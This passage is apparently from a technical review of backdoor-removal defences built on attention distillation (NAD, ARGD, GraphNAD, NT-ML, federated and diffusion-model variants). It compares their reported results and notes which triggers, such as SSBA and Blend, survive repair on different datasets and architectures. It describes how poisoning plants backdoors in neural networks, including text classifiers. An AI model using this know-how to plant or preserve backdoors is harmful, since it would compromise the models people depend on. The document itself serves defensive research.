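The steps of about 0.6 points are too small to interpret. An average over six attacks is steadier than one result, but Xia and colleagues report no repeated runs, and NAD's ASR on a single attack can differ by more than 5 points between apparently identical runs. It is therefore doubtful that the embedding loss helps, or that NAD's own penalty helps in this experiment.

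The ablation is also incomplete because Xia and colleagues always added the losses in the same order, and did not test the edge loss without the node loss or the embedding loss without the edge loss. They also did not test NAD with a stronger penalty. Adding the edge loss increases the total alignment penalty, and in the searches on β, a larger penalty alone often lowered ASR, so NAD with a retuned β would be the right control.

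### Small clean sets

The case for ARGD would be strongest if it helped defenders with very few clean images. The table gives the average ACC and ASR, in per cent, for clean sets of different sizes.

| Clean set | Plain fine-tuning | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.04 / 7.78 | 64.06 / 6.38 | 76.57 / 3.58 |
| 5% | 79.31 / 6.29 | 79.04 / 5.70 | 80.38 / 2.41 |
| 10% | 80.75 / 6.66 | 80.69 / 5.18 | 81.21 / 3.01 |
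| 20% | 82.17 / 4.38 | 82.31 / 3.91 | 82.52 / 2.64 |

With 1% of the training data, or 500 images, ARGD was 12.5 points more accurate than NAD and had an ASR 2.8 points lower. Xia and colleagues point out that its ASR of 3.58% was lower than any other method achieved even with 20% of the data. However, NAD's ASR with 20% was 3.91%, only a third of a point higher, and its student was almost 6 points more accurate than ARGD's with 1%.

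As the clean set grows, ARGD's average ASR falls from 3.58% to 2.41%, rises to 3.01%, then falls to 2.64%. More clean data should not make the repair worse, so variation of about half a point in these averages is probably chance.

The large accuracy gap at 1% comes from a very poor NAD result. NAD lowered accuracy by 17.6 points here, but by only 4.69 points in Li and colleagues' experiments with the same share of clean data. However, their NAD student kept more of the backdoor, with a much higher ASR of 35.93%.

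One would expect this pattern if the attention penalty was much stronger, relative to the rest of the training, in Xia and colleagues' runs. With only about 80 updates at this size, the student may also not have recovered from NAD's sharp early drop in accuracy. Xia and colleagues say they used NAD's published settings and mention no separate search for β at each size of clean set. Part of ARGD's advantage at 1% may therefore come from NAD being poorly tuned.

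Plain fine-tuning is a better comparison at this size because it has no β to set badly. ARGD was 0.5 points more accurate than fine-tuning, and its ASR was 4.2 points lower. That improvement is useful if it holds up, but much smaller than the comparison with NAD suggests.

ARGD was also slightly faster, reaching a low ASR by the fifth epoch, while NAD and fine-tuning needed six or seven. Each epoch is short on a clean set of this size, so this saves little time.

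### Teachers of other shapes

Xia and colleagues tested four teacher architectures against the Clean-Label attack. The teachers were almost certainly trained from scratch, because their accuracies of 62–69% are close to those of the networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10, and far below the 81.24% that a fine-tuned copy reached on this attack. The student was always the backdoored WRN-16-1 network, with an accuracy of 82.43% and an ASR of 45.94%. The table gives ACC and ASR in per cent.

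| Teacher | Teacher ACC | Student after NAD | Student after ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-10-1 | 62.31 | 60.46 / 5.96 | 70.78 / 4.55 |
| WRN-16-1 | 67.51 | 64.76 / 6.16 | 74.02 / 4.84 |
| WRN-16-2 | 68.93 | 66.63 / 7.98 | 76.11 / 5.46 |
| WRN-40-2 | 69.01 | 67.15 / 8.08 | 76.45 / 4.92 |

ARGD's students were 6.5 to 8.5 points more accurate than their teachers. With a fine-tuned teacher, ARGD gave an accuracy of 80.18% and an ASR of 5.32%. With the WRN-16-1 teacher trained from scratch, the ASR was half a point lower, but accuracy was 6 points lower. A fine-tuned copy is therefore also the better teacher for ARGD.

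The NAD students are again surprisingly poor. All four were about 2 to 3 points less accurate than their teachers, whereas in Li and colleagues' test against BadNets, NAD students were 13 to 16 points more accurate than teachers of this kind. The difference in attack seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal. An excessive attention penalty would also produce this result, by tying the student too closely to a weak teacher or by damaging the student's features. ARGD's largest advantages in accuracy thus appear in the two experiments where NAD performed far worse than Li and colleagues had found.

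### The missing tests

All ARGD results are for CIFAR-10 and a WRN-16-1 student, which has at most 64 channels in a layer. Wider networks could behave differently, and on larger images the choice of maps and how they are enlarged might matter more. The attacks all predate NAD. As in the original NAD experiments, there are no R-Acc figures.

Repeated runs would do most to settle whether ARGD is better than NAD. *InstantForget* (2026) reports NAD runs on ResNet-18 with three random seeds for each of four triggers, and the standard deviation of the ASR ranged from 0.1 to 6.5 points across triggers. If results on WRN-16-1 varied by a typical amount for that experiment, about 4.5 points, the difference between two six-attack averages would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, and ARGD's 3.3-point advantage would be unremarkable. ARGD did better than NAD on all six attacks, which suggests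 that the real variation was smaller, but we can't tell how much smaller without repeated runs. *TARE* (2026) evaluates NAD on fourteen independently backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, but ARGD has had no comparable test. NAD succeeded on thirteen of the networks and left a mean ASR of 2.2%.

No independent group appears to have published a re-run of ARGD on image classifiers. Later comparisons generally include NAD and leave ARGD out:

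- *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025) compares its defence with NAD and four other methods.
- *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) covers ten existing defences and uses CIFAR-10 with WRN-16-1, the setting in which ARGD would have been easiest to add.
- *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) tests six repair methods, including NAD and plain fine-tuning.

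Even Yue and colleagues, who had the ARGD code and extended their tests to GTSRB and an ImageNet subset, compared their new defence with NAD rather than ARGD. The evidence for ARGD's lead over NAD therefore comes from one paper, written by the people who proposed ARGD, though the missing comparisons are not evidence that ARGD fails.

Newer attacks would be a harder test. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, found that NAD left an average ASR of 49.49% on PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, against a set of attacks that included several recent ones. They did not test ARGD. Their own defence brought the average down to 4.49% by aligning the network's shallow maps with its deepest map, using extra classifiers attached to the shallow layers during training. This is some indirect evidence that comparing layers is useful, although the extra classifiers may have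 contributed as much as the alignment.

*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) applies the idea to graph neural networks, which classify structures such as proteins. Its method, GraphNAD, combines NAD-style attention transfer with a penalty on the relations between layers. It had the lowest ASR of the defences compared on four datasets. The models and attacks differ too much from ARGD's for this to count as a replication.

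## Variants that change what is aligned or the kind of model repaired

GraphNAD applies NAD's two steps to a graph neural network instead of an image classifier. A graph neural network classifies a structure of linked nodes, such as a molecule whose atoms are the nodes and whose bonds are the links. Each layer updates the list of numbers at every node using those of its neighbours. A graph has no height or width, so NAD's attention maps need a new definition. Other variants keep the image classifier but replace the teacher, what it teaches or the data.

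### Attention maps on a graph

*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* defines a map with one value for each node v:

A(v) = (d(v) / d_max) Σᵢ |Fᵢ(v)|ᵖ

Fᵢ(v) is the activation of channel i at the node, d(v) is the node's number of links, and d_max is the largest number of links at any node. The sum is NAD's attention operator with nodes in place of grid positions. The factor in front gives nodes with more links more weight. If the best-connected node has eight links, a node with two links and the same activations counts a quarter as much. A loosely attached trigger therefore influences the map less than a densely linked one. No reported experiment omits the factor, so its contribution is unknown.

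The attention loss is the same as NAD's, with p = 2. The penalty on relations between layers differs from ARGD's. For layers i and j, GraphNAD subtracts one layer's activations from the other's and divides the result by its norm:

R(i, j) = (Fⁱ − Fʲ) / ‖Fⁱ − Fʲ‖

ARGD's edges record how far apart two layers' attention maps are, whereas GraphNAD's R records only the direction of the change between layers. GraphNAD computes R from the raw activations, without pooling them into maps. Every layer has the same nodes, so nothing needs resizing, but subtracting one layer's activations from another's requires both layers to have the same number of channels.

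GraphNAD compares the teacher's R with the student's using a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. This distance takes a lot of computation for long lists of numbers, so the method projects the values onto lines and combines the distances along those lines. The total loss adds the attention and relation penalties, each with a weight of 1, to the classification loss.

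### What GraphNAD achieved

The main experiments used four datasets and three attacks. Sub-BA inserts a random subgraph as the trigger, GTA generates a trigger to suit each graph, and Motif-BA chooses a pattern of links based on how often it occurs in the data. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training graphs. The defender had 3% clean data, fine-tuned the teacher for 10 epochs and trained the student for 30. The table gives ASR (%) before and after the repair.

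| Dataset | Sub-BA | GTA | Motif-BA | Largest fall in ACC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 96.34 → 1.47 | 95.52 → 1.49 | 42.68 → 1.47 | 3.73 |
| COLLAB | 77.49 → 0.74 | 92.36 → 0.49 | 81.46 → 0.49 | 5.71 |
| AIDS | 80.86 → 0.62 | 100 → 0.62 | 77.50 → 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Fingerprint | 91.67 → 0.79 | 99.13 → 3.48 | 100 → 1.03 | 1.79 |

The main comparison did not include plain fine-tuning, but a preliminary test on PROTEINS did. Against GTA, fine-tuning the same type of network with 5% clean data left an ASR of 42.45%, and distilling its raw intermediate representations left 41.08%. GraphNAD used less data and left an ASR of 1.49%, much lower than both.

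The ASR on PROTEINS is nevertheless suspiciously low. The dataset has only two classes, so a triggered graph that isn't assigned the target label receives its true label. An ASR of 1.47% therefore means that the student classified 98.5% of triggered graphs correctly, while its accuracy on clean graphs was only 71.34%. A classifier with that accuracy would normally mistake many more graphs for the target class. The student may have learned to avoid predicting the target class, or to treat the trigger as evidence against it. A network that never predicted the target class would have an ASR of zero and an accuracy of about 60%, because 60% of the graphs belong to the other class.

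The test sets are also small. On PROTEINS, the choice of layer pairs moved ASR between 1.47% and 4.48%, a difference of at most two graphs, since 1.47% is one graph in 68.

In an ablation, ASR was 38.66% with neither penalty, 10.31% with the relation penalty alone, 3.61% with the attention penalty alone, and 0.62% with both. Accuracy was between 89.7% and 91.2% in the first three cases and 97.50% with both penalties. That increase may come from a change of test set, because the first three accuracies correspond to whole numbers of graphs out of 340, while 97.50% does not but is exactly 273 out of 280. The ablation is stronger evidence for the attention penalty than for the claim that the relation penalty preserves accuracy.

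The trigger-size test used triggers from 5% to 50% of the size of the original graph, or about 2 to 20 nodes for PROTEINS, whose graphs average 39 nodes. GraphNAD brought ASR close to zero at every size, while two of the three rival defences got worse as the trigger grew. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* argues that this is because any successful backdoor, large or small, leaves a difference between the intermediate layers of the backdoored and fine-tuned networks. When the attacker supplies a third or more of the final graph, the original label may no longer be correct, and ASR doesn't measure whether it is.

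GraphNAD also worked when the defender repaired the AIDS models with clean graphs from two other chemical datasets. ASR was below 9% in five of six cases and 18.04% in the other, but accuracy fell as low as 81.18%. In a further test, the attacker trained the trigger so that the backdoored model's attention maps resembled a clean model's. GraphNAD still reduced ASR to between 0% and 7.86%. Accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB, although the paper calls the loss minimal.

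### Training on inputs that activate the backdoor

Like NAD, GraphNAD trains only on clean samples. This is a weakness because, as *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* notes, these samples activate backdoor neurons only weakly.

*Neural Behavioral Alignment* (2023) addresses this by adding synthetic training samples made to provoke backdoor behaviour in the student. These samples activate the backdoor neurons, which then contribute to the mismatch with the teacher and receive a gradient. The defender doesn't need the real trigger, provided that the synthetic samples activate the same neurons. The method also replaces attention maps with a different representation of what the network's neurons do.

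This approach depends on the teacher in a way that NAD partly avoids by using only clean images. A synthetic sample that activates the backdoor in the student may also activate it in a poorly cleaned teacher, and the student would then copy the behaviour it is supposed to lose. The approach should work best when fine-tuning has already changed the teacher's response to these samples.

*BeDKD* (2025), a defence for text classifiers, uses poisoned samples. It first trains a module on a few clean examples with flipped labels, which destroys the module's ability to perform the ordinary task but preserves its response to the trigger, so it can identify poisoned data. Distillation then alternates between "trust" rounds, which reinforce correct behaviour on clean data, and "punish" rounds, which suppress the backdoor on the poisoned samples. The method reportedly reduces ASR by 98% on three datasets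 without significantly reducing clean accuracy. However, a defender who received only a model and a clean set has no poisoned samples to identify.

### Cross-attention in text-to-image models

If the defender knows the trigger, the model can serve as its own teacher. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues use this approach in *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) to repair Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generates an image from a text prompt. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, predicting at each step which part of the current image is noise. In their experiments, the trigger was a phrase in the prompt. A pixel backdoor made the model draw a patch in the top left corner, and a style backdoor made the whole image black and white.

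The poisoned text-to-image model generates normal images when the prompt lacks the trigger phrase. The method therefore uses the poisoned model with a clean prompt as the teacher, and the same model with that prompt plus the trigger as the student. It needs no fine-tuned copy to serve as the teacher, and the student trains directly on triggered inputs.

The student learns to match two things. One is the noise that the teacher predicts. The other is the teacher's cross-attention maps. Cross-attention is the transformer mechanism that connects the text to the image, and it has a separate map for each word, showing which parts of the image draw on that word. It is unrelated to NAD's maps, which simply add up a layer's activations. The loss is

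L = (1 − α) L_pred + α L_attn

where both terms are mean squared differences and α is 0.5.

The trigger words have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the teacher has no attention maps for them to match. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes: random noise, which scatters the attention across the image; a black image, which suppresses it; and the maps of random words placed where the trigger would be. People judged the images generated from 100 triggered prompts. The table gives the share of images without the patch or the altered style.

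| Method | Pixel backdoor | Style backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| noise matching only | 97% | 90% |
| with attention maps, random noise | 100% | 85% |
| with attention maps, black image | 98% | 93% |
| with attention maps, random words | 45% | 76% |
| fine-tuning on the original clean images | 97% | 81% |

The headline rates of 100% and 93% come from different versions. A defender who had to choose a version without knowing the type of backdoor would do best with the black image, which achieves 98% and 93%.

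Most of the removal comes from matching the predicted noise, which alone reached 97% and 90%. Adding the attention maps improved each figure by at most three percentage points. When α was 1, so that the student matched only the attention maps, the removal rate was 0% on 50 prompts. The argument for including the maps is that they keep the image closer to what the unpoisoned model would have generated. The evidence for this is a set of sample pictures, because the automatic score used in the experiments measures image quality, not resemblance. On that score, the random-noise version did slightly worse than noise matching alone, at 0.689 against 0.693.

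The main restriction is that the defender must know at least part of the trigger. When the full trigger was "New Trigger", training with only "New" removed the pixel backdoor from 99% of images, and training with only "Trigger" removed it from 95%. Although this kind of model is harder to repair, a defender who knows one of the two words has an easier problem than a NAD defender, who knows far less about the trigger, so the high removal rates do not show that this method is stronger than NAD.

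### Networks that teach themselves

Two defences for classifiers need neither a separate teacher nor the trigger. Both are described as self-attention distillation, but "attention" again means pooled activations, and "self" means that one part of the network supplies the maps for another.

*Redeem Myself* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents SAGE, a method that aligns the attention maps of deep layers with those of shallow ones. Huo and Wolter's explanation for this choice is that deep layers tend to focus on fine details, such as a subtle trigger. SAGE uses a small number of clean samples and adjusts the learning rate during training.

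Zhang and colleagues, in *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, distill in the opposite direction, so that the deepest part of the network teaches the shallow parts. They argue that parts carrying different amounts of the backdoor can clean one another, and cite NAD as a precedent. If both directions work, the shallow layers are probably not a clean reference, and the benefit may come from disturbing the network while it trains on clean labels.

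The small weight on Zhang and colleagues' attention loss also makes it hard to credit the attention maps with the fall in ASR without a run at β = 0. They set β to 0.03, and the distance between two normalised maps is at most 1.414, so each shallow branch adds at most about 0.042 to the loss. The classification losses of the added classifiers are usually much larger.

Their second stage uses the poisoned training set without its labels. The network predicts a class for a lightly altered version of each image. If it is confident enough, that class becomes the label for a heavily altered version of the same image. This lowered the average ASR from 4.49% to 1.89% and left accuracy 4.43 points higher than before any repair. The accuracy gain is unsurprising because the network can learn from many more images, but the defender needs the original training data to obtain it.

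Huo and Wolter's method, NT-ML, also requires the poisoned training data, as well as control over training. It produces two imperfect networks that teach each other:

1. The first network trains normally on the poisoned data. It becomes accurate and acquires the backdoor.
2. The second network trains on the first one's predicted probabilities, leaving out the probability of the labelled class. For a poisoned dog labelled "truck", the most probable remaining class is usually "dog".
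3. On a small clean set, the second network learns to match the first one's class probabilities, while the first learns to match the second's intermediate activations. Both also train on the true labels, and the defender keeps the second network.

Step 2 lowers the average ASR on CIFAR-10 only from 94.43% to 78.31%, so most of the backdoor removal happens in step 3. With one-way teaching, the student inherited its teacher's weakness and was either accurate but still backdoored, or less backdoored but also less accurate.

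With a 5% clean set on CIFAR-10, Huo and Wolter report the following averages over six attacks.

| Method | ASR | R-Acc | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 11.97% | 65.62% | 86.90% |
| NT-ML | 3.30% | 74.34% | 88.02% |

Clean-Label accounts for most of the gap in ASR. Without it, the averages would be 5.4% for NAD and 3.6% for NT-ML. The comparison also favours NT-ML because NAD doesn't use the poisoned training set.

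NT-ML provides a second test of whether pooling matters. In the original NAD experiments, matching raw activations left the BadNets backdoor almost intact. In NT-ML, average ASR was nearly the same with raw activations (3.30%) as with attention maps (3.49%). Huo and Wolter suggest that their two networks differ so little that pooling would hide part of the difference. But NAD's teacher and student are also similar, so this doesn't explain why the choice mattered so much there. The advantage of attention maps seems to depend on the rest of the procedure.

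### Many teachers in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients train copies of a shared model on their private data, and a server averages the copies into a new global model. A malicious client can plant a backdoor through the copy it sends back. Either the clients or the server can repair the model.

In federated learning, clients already have the clean data that NAD needs. In *Fed-NAD*, each honest client trains a teacher on its own data and uses it to clean the global model it receives. *SPFL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023) has clients supervise the new global model with features saved from their own previously cleaned model. *PFL-ALP* is designed for clients that hold very different data. It combines NAD on the client with knowledge from the client's personalised model, and groups clients on the server. *FLSAD* applies self-attention distillation to federated learning. All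 of these methods rely on honest clients to do the cleaning, and a malicious client can skip it.

Repair on the server avoids that problem. *BadCleaner* (2024) introduced attention-based distillation from several teachers, and *MULTIKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scheme to graph networks. In each round, the server uses every client's model as a teacher and trains the averaged model, the student, on a small set of clean, labelled graphs. The student must match each teacher's node maps and the similarities between that teacher's layers.

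*MULTIKD* measures those similarities more simply than GraphNAD. It subtracts the mean from each map, divides by the standard deviation, and takes the cosine between every pair of layers, which is then an ordinary correlation coefficient.

The server doesn't try to exclude malicious teachers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that even a backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs and can pass on useful knowledge. That makes such a teacher less harmful, but not necessarily helpful. In the original NAD experiments, the student's ASR fell only slightly with a backdoored teacher. The honest clients' models presumably remove the backdoor, so the method should weaken as their share falls.

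*MULTIKD* left an ASR of 0.11% to 8.60% across four datasets and four attacks, the lowest of the five defences in every case. The 8.60% slightly exceeds the 8% limit given in the abstract. The random-subgraph backdoors were weak before any defence was applied, with ASRs of 24% to 32%. Three of the datasets have only two classes and accuracies of 69–76%, so the lowest ASRs on them are hard to interpret, as they are for GraphNAD.

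*BadCleaner* and *MULTIKD* share several authors with *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, so the three papers are not independent support for combining attention maps with distillation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose in *DSBP* a way to distill from several teachers without any real data, for a server that has no clean samples.

### The variants compared

The table sets the main variants beside standard NAD. None of them targets vision transformers.

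| Method | What the student matches | Source of the teacher | Data needed | Model type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | attention maps, layer by layer | fine-tuned copy | clean set | image classifier |
| Neural Behavioral Alignment | a representation of neural behaviour | separate network | clean set and synthetic samples | image classifier |
| GraphNAD, in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* | node maps and changes between layers | fine-tuned copy | 3% clean graphs | graph network |
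| Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues | predicted noise and cross-attention maps | same model, prompt without trigger | prompts and at least part of the trigger | text-to-image diffusion model |
| SAGE, in *Redeem Myself* | maps of shallower layers | same network | small clean set | classifier |
| Zhang and colleagues | map of the deepest layer | same network | 5% clean set; poisoned images for the second stage | image classifier |
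| NT-ML, by Huo and Wolter | class probabilities | normally trained network, which learns from the student in turn | poisoned training set and clean set | image classifier |
| *Fed-NAD* | attention maps | network trained by each honest client | the client's own clean data | federated model |
| *MULTIKD* | node maps and similarities between layers | all participating clients' models | small clean set on the server | federated graph network |

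## Which attacks survive the procedure

In the original experiments, Li and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10% of the training data, and only the Trojan attack still had a success rate above 10% after NAD. NAD fails more often in later tests by other groups, which cover newer attacks, lighter poisoning and larger datasets. In these failures, either the backdoor survives or the repair ruins the classifier.

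### NAD in BackdoorBench

The 2024 edition of BackdoorBench is the broadest of these tests. Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences at poisoning ratios of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The datasets were CIFAR-10, GTSRB, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of 64×64 photographs). The architectures were PreActResNet-18, VGG-19, ConvNeXt-tiny (a newer convolutional network) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

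Every combination of these would make 15,360 tests, but Wu and colleagues report 11,492. Some combinations are impossible. Clean-Label and SIG alter only images of the target class, and each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet, so neither attack can reach a 5% poisoning ratio on those datasets.

Several of the attacks are newer than those in the original NAD experiments:

- **Low-frequency** adds a smooth pattern without the fine grain that makes many triggers easy to detect.
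- **SSBA** uses a neural network to hide a short string in each image, so the trigger differs from image to image.
- **BPP** reduces the number of colours in the image.

The benchmark also includes WaNet and the input-aware attack, both of which Gao and colleagues tested. These two attacks and BPP require the attacker to control the training process as well as the data, while the low-frequency attack and SSBA require only poisoned data.

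Wu and colleagues published full results for CIFAR-10 with the 2022 edition. The table gives three of them, as percentages, for PreActResNet-18 at a poisoning ratio of 10%. DER was calculated from these figures.

| Attack | Before: ACC / ASR / R-Acc | After NAD: ACC / ASR / R-Acc | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | 90.67 / 98.26 / 1.66 | 93.18 / 1.68 / 91.12 | 0.983 |
| WaNet | 91.25 / 89.73 / 9.76 | 93.17 / 22.98 / 72.69 | 0.834 |
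| SSBA | 92.88 / 97.86 / 1.99 | 91.91 / 77.40 / 20.86 | 0.597 |

The procedure removes the Input-aware backdoor almost completely. The ASR is about the same as a clean network's, and the student classifies triggered images almost as accurately as clean ones. With SSBA, the student still assigns the target label to more than three quarters of triggered images. The low-frequency attack falls in between, with an ASR of 47.83% and an R-Acc of 47.49%.

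The original experiments did not measure R-Acc. The figures here show that, for all four attacks, the repaired classifier gives the true label to most triggered images that it no longer assigns to the target class. After the WaNet repair, it assigns only about 4% of triggered images to some other wrong class. So on CIFAR-10, a low ASR after NAD usually means that the classifier classifies triggered images correctly again.

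SSBA and the low-frequency attack, which only poison data, left much stronger backdoors after the procedure than Input-aware and WaNet did. One might expect the reverse, because an attacker using Input-aware or WaNet controls training and so has more power.

These runs all used the same loss weights. NAD can do better against WaNet when β is tuned for that attack. In Gao and colleagues' search, a β of 1,000 reduced WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 11.8%. The table therefore shows which attacks survive NAD with the published settings, and some of them would not survive a well-tuned run.

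### Models that already fit the clean set

Wu and colleagues found that when a defence searches the training data for poisoned images, more poisoning makes the backdoor stronger and harder to remove, since more of those images go undetected. But for four defences that fine-tune on clean data, including NAD, the ASR after repair first rose and then fell sharply as the poisoning ratio grew.

The rise occurs because some attacks barely plant a backdoor at a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, which is only 50 images on CIFAR-10. With more poisoned images, the backdoor is stronger to begin with, so more of it can survive.

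To explain the fall, Wu and colleagues looked at how well the backdoored model already fits the clean set. They compared Clean-Label models at poisoning ratios of 5% and 10%, using plain fine-tuning as the defence. Before any repair, the model with 5% poisoning classified 99% of the clean set correctly, so it had almost nothing left to learn from these images, and fine-tuning changed its neurons' average activations very little. The model with 10% poisoning classified 92% correctly, and its activations changed much more.

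The same reasoning should apply to NAD, because the student has little to learn from a teacher that fine-tuning has hardly changed. However, Wu and colleagues took these measurements only for plain fine-tuning and a single attack, so applying the explanation to NAD is a plausible extension of their results.

Clean-Label is also an unusual case because 10% of CIFAR-10 is exactly one class. At that poisoning ratio, the attacker has altered all 5,000 training images of class 0, so the network has never trained on a clean one. If it still classifies 99% of images from the other nine classes correctly, an overall accuracy of 92% would mean that it recognises only about 29% of clean images from class 0.

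If so, fine-tuning at this ratio teaches the network what an ordinary image of the target class looks like. That correction is much larger than the one it would make to most backdoored models, and it directly affects the target class. BadNets and Blend do not alter the original images of the target class, so heavy poisoning need not lower the network's accuracy on the clean set in the same way, and the fall in their curves may have a different cause.

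The three CIFAR-10 results in the table offer some support for the general explanation. The Input-aware and WaNet networks started with the lowest clean accuracy, and NAD raised it by about 2 points, so they still had something to learn from the clean images. The SSBA network started with higher accuracy, lost a point and kept most of its backdoor. But these accuracies were measured on test images, while the explanation is about how well a network fits the clean set, and three attacks are too few to establish a pattern.

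Wu and colleagues also estimated the sharpness of the loss, which is how quickly it rises when the weights change slightly, for networks repaired after BadNets and Blend attacks. On clean images, the loss was flat after NAD but sharper after two other defences. They take this as a sign that NAD is a milder repair. Sharpness does not measure how far the weights have moved, though, so this is only indirect evidence that NAD changes the network too little.

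The rise and fall is unlikely to be due to random variation. For the 2022 edition, Wu and colleagues repeated their runs with five random seeds and found almost the same curves, with small differences between seeds for most defences. They repeated plain fine-tuning but not NAD.

Some backdoors remain hard to remove at a high poisoning ratio. SSBA still had an ASR of 77.40% at 10%, and the BadNets curve on DenseNet-161 kept rising. A defender couldn't predict from the ratio alone whether NAD would work.

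This result changes how to read the original experiments, because they used poisoning ratios near the upper end of the benchmark's range, where fine-tuning can begin to work well. An attacker who poisons fewer images may plant a backdoor that is harder to remove, as in Huang and colleagues' tuned runs on Clean-Label.

### Blend and other faint triggers

Blend dates from 2017 but is still one of the hardest attacks in the benchmark to defend against. Wu and colleagues found that most defences had a low DER against it on all four datasets, while most had a high DER against BadNets.

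They also varied one of NAD's loss weights on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned. Weak distillation did not lower the ASR for Blend, and strong distillation severely reduced accuracy. Gao and colleagues had the same difficulty on GTSRB, where no β they tried removed Blend while keeping the classifier accurate.

In other tests, NAD removed Blend easily. Li and colleagues reduced its ASR to 4.04% on CIFAR-10, and Gao and colleagues reached 3.4% on the same dataset with a tuned β. Whether Blend survives NAD therefore depends heavily on the setting.

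The trigger may account for part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues blended in random noise, while Wu and colleagues blended in a Hello Kitty cartoon, both at a strength of 0.2. A cartoon has large shapes and outlines, which a convolutional network can detect with the same filters it uses for ordinary objects. Fine-tuning on clean images would tend to preserve those filters. Random noise resembles nothing in the clean images, so fine-tuning would be less likely to preserve a detector for it. No one has run NAD on both patterns with everything else held fixed, and the two groups also used different networks and loss weights.

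Blend's trigger covers the whole image, but its size alone doesn't explain why the attack survives NAD. The SIG and Refool triggers also cover the whole image, and those attacks had the lowest ASRs after NAD in the original experiments. A large trigger also doesn't protect Blend from the random alterations that NAD applies during training, because those alterations apply to clean images, which contain no trigger.

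Another possible cause is that the network has learned the Blend trigger especially well. Wu and colleagues counted how often a network forgot a training image, meaning that it classified the image as labelled in one epoch and got it wrong in the next. For Blend, forgetting became rarer as the attacker poisoned more images or made the pattern stronger. With enough of both, the network forgot poisoned images less often than clean ones.

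Memorisation may contribute to Blend's survival, but it can't be the main explanation for the benchmark's results. If it were, heavily poisoned models would be the hardest to repair, because stable memories ought to be hard to erase by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found the reverse above a certain poisoning ratio.

### Many classes and large images

Wu and colleagues found that most defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. They call it the large dataset of the four and recommend testing future defences on similar datasets.

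The amount of clean data per class doesn't explain the drop. A 5% clean set has 250 images per class on CIFAR-10, but only 25 on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. If having fewer images were the reason, defences should have done as badly on CIFAR-100 as on Tiny ImageNet.

The Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100 experiments differ in several other ways, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many classes, and PreActResNet-18 reaches a clean accuracy of 57.81% on it, compared with 70.97% on CIFAR-100. According to the benchmark's 2022 supplement, Wu and colleagues also trained for twice as many epochs on Tiny ImageNet, with a different learning-rate schedule, and used a larger BadNets trigger.

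Larger attention maps may also weaken NAD on Tiny ImageNet. If the network shrinks every image by the same factor, 64×64 images give maps with four times as many positions as 32×32 images, so the same β may be only a quarter as strong. However, most of the other defences don't use attention maps, and they did worse on Tiny ImageNet too.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested NAD on a wider range of datasets. They reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran 16 of the defences on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and the full 1,000-class ImageNet. They used four architectures, including one vision transformer, and poisoning ratios from 0.5% to 20%.

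NAD was one of the two best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100. On MNIST, it left an ASR of roughly 10–18%, with little difference between trigger types. On CIFAR-100, the two defences reduced the ASR for patches and patterns added to the image to 1% or less.

The ASRs on MNIST may overstate how much of the backdoors remains. Abad and colleagues define ASR over all triggered inputs and do not mention excluding images that already belong to the target class. If they counted those images, a clean network would have an ASR of about 10% on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-100. The best results on both datasets are close to these values, so NAD may have removed some of the backdoors completely.

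Blend, which adds a pattern to the image, was one of the five attacks in the study. If the figure of 1% or less includes Blend, NAD removed it on CIFAR-100, although Wu and colleagues found it hard to remove on every dataset.

On ImageNet, NAD severely reduced clean accuracy with every architecture. Most of the other defences also failed, either by leaving a high ASR or by ruining the classifier. The one that succeeded, META-SIFT, filters the data before training, so a defender who has only the finished model could not use it.

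When NAD fails against SSBA, the student still classifies well but keeps the backdoor. On ImageNet, NAD instead destroys the classifier, which the defender would notice immediately from clean accuracy.

Too large a β or learning rate would produce this kind of collapse. Huang and colleagues got usable NAD results on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, where they searched for β separately. Tuning might therefore make NAD work on the full dataset, but 1,000 classes are a much harder test than 30. Abad and colleagues' results do not show which settings, if any, would work.

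### Vision transformers

NAD's good results on CIFAR-100 came from the three convolutional networks. Abad and colleagues found that many of the defences performed worst on ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, and that many also damaged its accuracy on MNIST. They conclude that a defence's performance still depends on the type of network, and suggest that repairing a transformer requires methods that use patterns across the whole image.

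An earlier test suggests that NAD could fail on transformers by reducing clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored ViT-B/16 on clean CIFAR-10 images, which lowered ASR substantially but also reduced clean accuracy. They did not run NAD in that test, but NAD makes its teacher by plain fine-tuning, and a student that copies such a teacher would probably lose accuracy too.

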